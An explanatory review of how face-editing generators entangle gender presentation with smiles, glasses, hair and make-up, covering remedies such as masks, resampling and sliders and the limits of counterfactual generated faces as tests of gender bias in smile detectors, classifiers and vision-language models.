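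### Drawing glasses on the same person

Digitally adding glasses to a photograph gives two versions of one person to compare, with the same gender, age and hair. White used this approach for blur. Plesh, Peer and Štruc (2022) used it for glasses in *GlassesGAN*, so they didn't need photographs of people wearing glasses to find the direction for glasses.

One method places variations of 28 hand-drawn frames on 1,000 photographs of people without glasses, then uses an encoder to find the corresponding StyleGAN2 codes. When the generator produces images from these codes, the crude outlines become realistic glasses with shadows and reflections. The average difference between the codes with and without glasses gives the direction for adding glasses. Variations among the codes with glasses give further directions for properties such as size, roundness and thickness.

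The generator itself learned from FFHQ, which includes people with glasses, so it could still make a woman look slightly more masculine when it turns a drawn outline into glasses. Scoring the generated faces for apparent gender would show whether this happens.

A mask limits such changes in the finished edit. A program finds the glasses in the generated picture and blends only that region into the original photograph. The mask reduced the change in identity, as measured with a face-recognition model, from 0.62 to 0.17. Without the mask, GlassesGAN changed identity slightly more than InterFaceGAN did (0.58), so the good likeness comes from the mask rather than the direction.

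A mask suits glasses because they cover a small, well-defined area. A smile also moves the cheeks and changes the area around the eyes, and turning the head changes almost the entire picture. Even with glasses, the program sometimes treated eyebrows as part of the frame or drew the glasses over hair that should have covered them.

### Changing the mix of generated faces

To get a more varied collection of faces, users can leave a generator unchanged and draw rare combinations more often. Tan and colleagues did this with StyleGAN2. For each combination, such as women with glasses, they moved random codes along the relevant directions and kept those whose pictures the classifier confirmed as matching. They fitted a statistical model to the codes they kept, which let them draw any number of new ones, and sampled equally from every combination.

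Resampling reduced the imbalance for gender and glasses from 0.2808 to 0.0013. Even if all the remaining imbalance came from a link between the two traits, their correlation would be only about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.25 before. The measured improvement may be somewhat overstated if, as seems likely, the same classifier selected the codes and measured the final balance. Resampling also doesn't correct the attribute vectors, so editing one of these faces along the old glasses direction would have the same side effects as before.

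*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) changes the mix of women and men in a text-to-image model's output by adjusting internal features related to gender. In its example pictures of firefighters, smiles and glasses mostly stayed the same, while other methods often distorted or lost such details.

Balancing the training photographs would change the model itself, but CelebA has only about 2,700 pictures of women with glasses. A set with equal numbers of women and men, with and without glasses, could therefore contain at most about 10,800 of the dataset's 202,599 pictures. Keeping all the pictures and repeating the rare ones would mean showing the model each picture of a woman with glasses about 42 times as often as each picture of a woman without them.

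The benefits are also uncertain. Perera and Patel trained diffusion models on gender-balanced photographs, but the models still did not reliably produce equal numbers of women and men. The researchers did not measure glasses or smiles.

### Remedies for newer editors

Some editors that researchers still use for comparison change a person's apparent gender while editing something else. Example pictures in *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) show HFGI and StyleRes doing this when they remove a smile, and *LatRef-Diff* (2026) shows VecGAN++ doing it when it makes a face look older. Both papers present competing editors, and selected pictures don't show how often such failures occur.

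Several remedies for text-guided models use sliders, controls that gradually strengthen or weaken one trait. Training a separate slider for each trait can leave the traits entangled. *CompSlider* (2025) gives the example of an earlier age slider that also put a hat on a man. Its own method controls several traits jointly. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise uses one model for many traits, including smiles, make-up and glasses. It outperformed separate sliders when changing several traits at once, but this result does not show whether a smile edit affects women and men equally.

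Another option is to restrict how much of the latent code an edit can change. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) tested this on an editor that added make-up to a man when asked to give him a fringe. The editor also tended to strengthen women's make-up. With the restriction, it added the fringe and kept the man's appearance otherwise similar.

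*VIBE* (2026) constrains the training examples for a text-guided editor. Its developers used sliders to make before-and-after pairs of pictures and required the estimated gender to stay the same within each pair. The estimated age could change by at most three years, except in age edits. If the gender check gives only a yes-or-no answer, it will catch an edit that makes a woman look like a man, but not one that makes her look slightly more masculine.

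Another possible remedy is to change the generation process, but averaging the prompts for women and men during the early steps leaves most of the gender difference in smiles and accessories.

No one appears to have counted an editor's side effects on women and men before and after applying any of these remedies. A tester could do so with the method in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* by running an editor with and without a remedy and adding columns for apparent gender, make-up and expression to the paper's table of side effects.

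### Labels and rare combinations

Most of these methods can protect only traits for which someone has labels or a classifier. For balancing, each additional yes-or-no trait also doubles the number of combinations, so four traits have 16 and ten have 1,024. A sample of 1,000 faces, as in Doubinsky and colleagues' main experiment, could not include every combination of ten traits.

Generating more faces helps only if the generator produces the rare combinations often enough. When Doubinsky and colleagues increased their sample from 1,000 to 10,000 faces, there were too few faces with some combinations. The side effects of glasses edits rose from 0.038 to 0.099, and those of gender edits from 0.041 to 0.099. Repeating the rare faces reduced these to 0.055 for glasses and 0.035 for gender. The larger sample also made the edits stronger.

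Repeating a few faces gives their other traits more weight, which can create new couplings. Suppose 60% of the available women with glasses have curly hair, compared with 30% of everyone else, and nobody has labelled curls. With CelebA's proportions of women and men, an unbalanced glasses vector would contain about 6% of the change from uncurled to curly hair. After balancing by gender, it would contain 15%, because women would make up half of the people with glasses instead of a fifth. Doubinsky and colleagues also warn that balancing can occasionally worsen couplings with unlabelled traits.

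Projection and face-specific directions avoid counting combinations, but they still need a direction or a classifier for each protected trait. They may also reduce image quality when used on real photographs. Han and colleagues found that edits of inverted photographs looked slightly worse than edits of faces generated from random codes.

### Is long hair part of gender presentation?

An editor's designers have to decide what gender presentation includes before they can protect it. Long hair, make-up and beards strongly affect whether observers see a woman or a man, but they are also individual choices. Designers also have to decide which facial features count. *LatRef-Diff* treats a change in mouth shape as a side effect of making a face less masculine, though some viewers might consider it part of the requested change.

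People use hair, make-up and beards to express gender, and observers rely on them to judge it, so there are good reasons to count them as part of gender presentation. Someone who asks to look more feminine may expect different hair or make-up. Excluding these features would reduce gender presentation to the shape of the face, and an edit might then have little visible effect. In CelebA, lipstick and the Male label have a correlation of −0.79. If the lipstick and gender directions had a cosine of the same size, removing lipstick from the gender direction would leave only 61% of its length.

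The argument for treating these features separately is that many men have long hair and many women wear no make-up. An edit that changes them all together presents one stereotyped appearance as what a woman or a man should look like. This is one reason Denton and colleagues declined to edit faces along the Male direction. Separate controls also allow combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a man wearing lipstick, without changing the rest of the face.

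The choice of what to hold constant affects even a simple lipstick edit. Suppose a classifier's gender score adds up contributions from face shape, hair and make-up. Lipstick makes the score more feminine, so an editor that holds the total constant has to make something else more masculine, perhaps the jaw. Holding the jaw and hair fixed avoids this, but many observers will then see the whole face as more feminine. That effect follows from adding lipstick, as requested, so it isn't a failure to separate traits.

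The case is clearer for smiles and glasses, because a user who edits either one has not asked to change hair, make-up or face shape. An editor should preserve these features, whichever definition of gender presentation its designers prefer. Checking only the overall gender score can miss changes to them, since the effects of a softer jaw and shorter hair on the score could cancel out.

When users edit gender presentation itself, Han and colleagues' method lets them choose which other traits to hold fixed. However, the method requires a yes-or-no classifier for each trait, so it can't handle hairstyle or hair colour, which are among the features users might most want to control.

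## Can generated faces be trusted to test other systems for gender bias?

Generated faces can show that a system reacts to a visible change in a face, provided someone has checked that nothing else relevant to the system's task changed too. Few published tests include a thorough enough check to show that gender alone caused the reaction.

### How a test with altered faces works

A smile detector's error rates on photographs of women and men can differ because the detector works differently for each group or because the photographs differ. For example, the women might be smiling more broadly. With a generator, a tester can change only the apparent gender of each face, creating what researchers call a counterfactual, and then measure the average change in the detector's score. Researchers use the same calculation to look for side effects of an edit, assuming that the detector is reliable. The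 bias test instead assumes that the edit changed only gender, so a change in score alone isn't enough to tell whether the detector or the edit is at fault.

Suppose the detector's score depends on the smile and on gender presentation:

change in score = b₁ × (change in smile) + b₂ × (change in gender presentation).

A fair detector has b₂ = 0. If the gender edit also weakens the smile, a fair detector's score still falls, correctly. Without balancing, White's method gives a gender vector for CelebA that contains about 13% of a smile, which would make even a perfect detector look biased. A coupling can also hide a bias. If a detector wrongly gave masculine faces higher smile scores, the weaker smile would offset the error.

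### A smile detector tested with make-up and beards

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested a smile detector they had trained on CelebA. They generated faces with a PGGAN and found each trait's direction by fitting a boundary between 800 codes with the trait and 800 without it. They made smiling equally common in both groups to keep it out of the directions, and also balanced the Male label.

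Several of the edits change features that viewers associate with gender, although none follows the Male direction itself. The table gives the share of answers that flipped after a step of length 1 in each direction.

| Edit | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Make the face younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
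| Remove a beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Add heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

Facial hair made the detector detect fewer smiles, and make-up made it detect more. If the edits had disturbed the pictures at random, the answers would probably have flipped in both directions at more similar rates. The detector's errors on real CelebA photographs fit the pattern in the edited pictures. It missed 11.2% of men's smiles and 5.0% of women's, and it wrongly detected a smile on 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men.

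Denton and colleagues checked by eye whether the edits had changed expressions. The mouth looked nearly identical after edits to age, hair colour, stubble and make-up, but the high-cheekbones edit changed it, so they drew no conclusion from that edit. They left a larger test with independent raters to future work.

The cheekbone edit changed the mouth even after balancing had made smiling equally common in both groups of codes. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no label does not record how broad a smile is, and broader smiles lift the cheeks more. If people with lipstick smile more broadly in CelebA, the lipstick direction could also contain a trace of a smile. Even a trace too faint to see could flip the detector's answer for faces near its threshold.

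The make-up edit sometimes also changed hair length or a beard. Almost no CelebA pictures with heavy make-up are labelled Male, so there were few examples for balancing to use to separate make-up from gender. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the detector reacts to a set of feminine or masculine features, but weaker evidence about the effect of make-up alone.

### Matched faces judged by people

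In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), people judged the faces at both stages of the test. They first rated 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces. The team used these ratings, instead of a classifier's labels, to find the directions, then adjusted each direction to run parallel to the boundaries of all the other rated traits, so that moving along it should not change them. Before this correction, shortening a person's hair also made the face more masculine.

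Next, the team generated 1,000 matched series of eight faces. Each series covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every picture for each of seven traits, including smiling, and for how fake it looked. The team labeled the pictures using these ratings rather than the generator's settings, so a face generated to look female counted as male if people saw a man. The two rounds needed about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200.

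The systems under test were two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. On the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of politicians from Africa and Scandinavia, both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, which suggests a bias involving skin colour. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered.

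Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair. The portraits include almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will appear to fail because of skin colour. A developer relying on the portraits would therefore add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one relying on the generated faces would add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

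But changing one attribute of a generated face sometimes changed another. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes added a beard, which may be why long hair did not increase errors on men. Making a dark-skinned face female tended to add earrings, and nobody had rated the faces for earrings. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, they would have made fewer errors on dark-skinned women than they would have without the earrings, and the test would have understated the effect of skin colour. The finding that skin colour hardly matters is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length does.

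The team also discarded pictures that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin colour or hair length, leaving 5,713 of 8,000. This made the groups clearer, but the results do not cover people whose gender presentation is ambiguous, and gender classifiers may be least reliable for them.

### Smiles in tests of recognition and social judgement

The same approach can test face recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups. They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version in the same way. Nine people rated each picture for traits such as expression and perceived gender, and the ratings followed the intended changes. The three recognition programs tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian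 faces than on White ones.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used an extended set of these faces to measure how strongly CLIP associates a face with descriptions such as "a friendly person". Changing the smile altered these associations more than changing the age did. If women in a collection of photographs smile more than men, a difference in CLIP's associations between the two groups may therefore be due to smiles rather than gender. The same problem would arise with generated faces if the gender edit added a smile.

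On six common measures of bias, the generated faces gave similar results to two collections of real photographs. This makes it less likely that CLIP treats generated faces differently from real ones, but it does not show that each edit changed only one trait. Hausladen and colleagues found that brightness differed slightly between the versions for different genders and racial groups, and in their experiment lighting mattered about as much as age.

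### Editing only the face in real photographs

Text-guided editors let testers start from real photographs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Nano Banana Pro make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, covering two genders and five racial groups. They told it to change only the face and to keep the expression, apparent age, pose, clothes and background. They then asked five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to judge the people.

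The models favoured men when they had to choose which of two versions earned more, and women when asked whom they would rather approach for directions. However, the models were prompted to imitate how people might judge others, even if those judgements were stereotypes. Their choices therefore show which stereotypes they can reproduce, but not necessarily how they would treat an applicant.

In a more realistic task, three of the models received a short biography and a portrait and were asked for a salary. Across all occupations, none showed a statistically significant gender difference, although two did for cooks.

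Chen and colleagues checked for changes in expression by having a vision-language model label each picture as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the pictures (about 58), the label differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. The paper does not report how many of these pictures showed women. If all of them did, a quarter of the versions showing women would have had a different expression from the rest. The check would also miss a smile that only became wider, because it used just three labels.

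The team repeated the question about asking for directions without the changed expressions. The groups' ranking stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.94), but their win rates moved by about 7 percentage points on average. The team did not repeat the questions about income or salary.

A woman's face on a man's body might also look odd and affect the answers. The team therefore separated versions whose new face matched the gender of the person in the original photograph from those whose face did not. By their measure, the gap in estimated salary between men and women was 0.112 for matching versions and 0.148 for mismatched ones.

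Taken alone, the matching versions are a poor control, because they compare men in photographs of men with women in photographs of women, so clothes and poses differ again. The two figures are more useful together. If the face and the rest of the photograph have separate effects that add up, then

matching gap = face + rest, and mismatched gap = face − rest.

The face then accounts for (0.112 + 0.148) / 2 = 0.130, and the rest of the photograph for −0.018. The salary gap came almost entirely from the edited face, though the face's share includes the effect of any change in expression.

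### A smile detector tested with a text-guided editor

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the problem in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used InstructPix2Pix, an early text-guided editor, to change the apparent gender of people in photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Five people examined each pair of original and edited photos, and the team kept only 144 of 632 pairs. An ordinary smile detector gave different answers for the two photos in 18.1% of the pairs they kept.

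A second panel of five people then judged whether the edits had preserved smiling, blond hair and grey hair. The average for the three traits was 93.75%, which leaves an average failure rate of 6.25%. If every failure concerned the smile, the smile would have changed in three times that share of the pairs, 18.75%, or 27 pairs. The detector changed its answer on 26. Hair colour probably accounts for some of the failures, so 27 is the worst case, but the published average doesn't rule out that the detector was mostly right.

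The editor also tended to remove make-up when turning women into men, and the team told the first panel not to reject pictures for that reason alone. Denton and colleagues had already found that make-up affects a smile detector, so some of the answers may have changed because of make-up rather than the shape of the face.

A detector that passes such a test can still be unfair in other ways. Jung and colleagues trained a smile detector to treat original and edited pictures alike, which halved the share of answers that changed after editing, to 9.2%. On unedited photographs, however, the largest gap in error rates between women and men rose slightly, from 7.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The team attributes this to the detector relying more on features associated with gender that the edits left unchanged, such as hair length. In a similar experiment, a retrained blond-hair detector did react more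 to changes in hair length, which altered 20.4% of its answers, up from 15.3% before retraining.

Some newer tests control expression less carefully. *GeoBiaset* (2026) edits the people in photographs to test systems that guess where the photographs were taken. Its editing prompt includes "Make the person pretty", which an editor might follow by adding make-up or a smile to women but making different changes to men. The background may also vary between versions, which matters even more because the task is to recognise a place.

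### Can a generator vouch for itself?

A generator learns from photographs in which gender is linked to smiles, hair and make-up, so its output cannot prove that its edits are free of those links. Checking the edits with another model helps only partly, because that model may have learned the same links.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of editor matters. They remade 120 of their pictures with a second editor, from OpenAI, and repeated the multiple-choice questions about salary and education with three models. In three of the six combinations of model and question, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors in only half of the occupations, no more often than expected by chance. The overall spread of answers changed less between editors. Chance could explain much of the disagreement because there were only two photographs per occupation, but either way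 the results do not support a claim about gender in any one occupation.

Defenders of generated faces usually reply that photographs of real people are confounded too, and the politicians' portraits show how misleading such photographs can be. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between one model's (Gemini's) answers for women and men was 44% to 88% smaller on the edited pictures than on an earlier collection of ordinary photographs. The two collections show different people, so the reduction cannot be attributed to better control alone.

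This reply shows that photographs are not a neutral standard, but not that the edits are neutral. The practical advantage of generated faces is that a tester who discovers a coupling can measure it, correct the direction and make new pictures, whereas a photograph collection with no short-haired, light-skinned women cannot supply them. But only real photographs show how often a system fails on the people who will encounter it. Denton and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing because both kinds of evidence support it. Where the two disagree, as over skin colour in gender classifiers, neither should be preferred by default.

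### Checks for a credible test

- **Measure the smile itself.** People may see more of a smile on a feminine face, just as a detector might. Raters could judge the mouth with the rest of the face covered, or a program could measure the curve of the lips, as Ginosar and colleagues did for yearbooks. The results should appear separately for each trait and for each direction of the gender edit.
- **Correct for what remains.** If people see a slightly stronger smile after an edit, the tester can estimate how much that alone would raise the detector's score, and subtract it. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a regression on all the rated traits for this purpose.
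- **Include a change that should not matter.** When Chen and colleagues mirrored their pictures, 18% of the answers about salary and 9% of those about education changed. A raw count of changed answers therefore says little about bias without such a baseline.
- **Edit every picture in the comparison.** Comparing an original with an edited version also tests the system's reaction to traces of editing. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only edited versions.
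- **Count failed edits by group.** In the CelebA part of their study, Jung and colleagues' raters rejected 80% of the edits that began with a man and 57% of those that began with a woman. The surviving pictures may not represent both groups equally well. Editors can also differ in how well they make the same change: in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, two editors added or altered facial hair less successfully on women than on men.
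- **Repeat the test with another generator.** Ideally, the second one should have different training photographs, since two generators trained on the same collection may share its couplings.
- **Name the features that changed.** "The detector sees fewer smiles when a goatee is added" is a claim that others can check in the pictures. "The detector is biased against men" also covers hair, clothes, expressions and everything else that the edit left alone.
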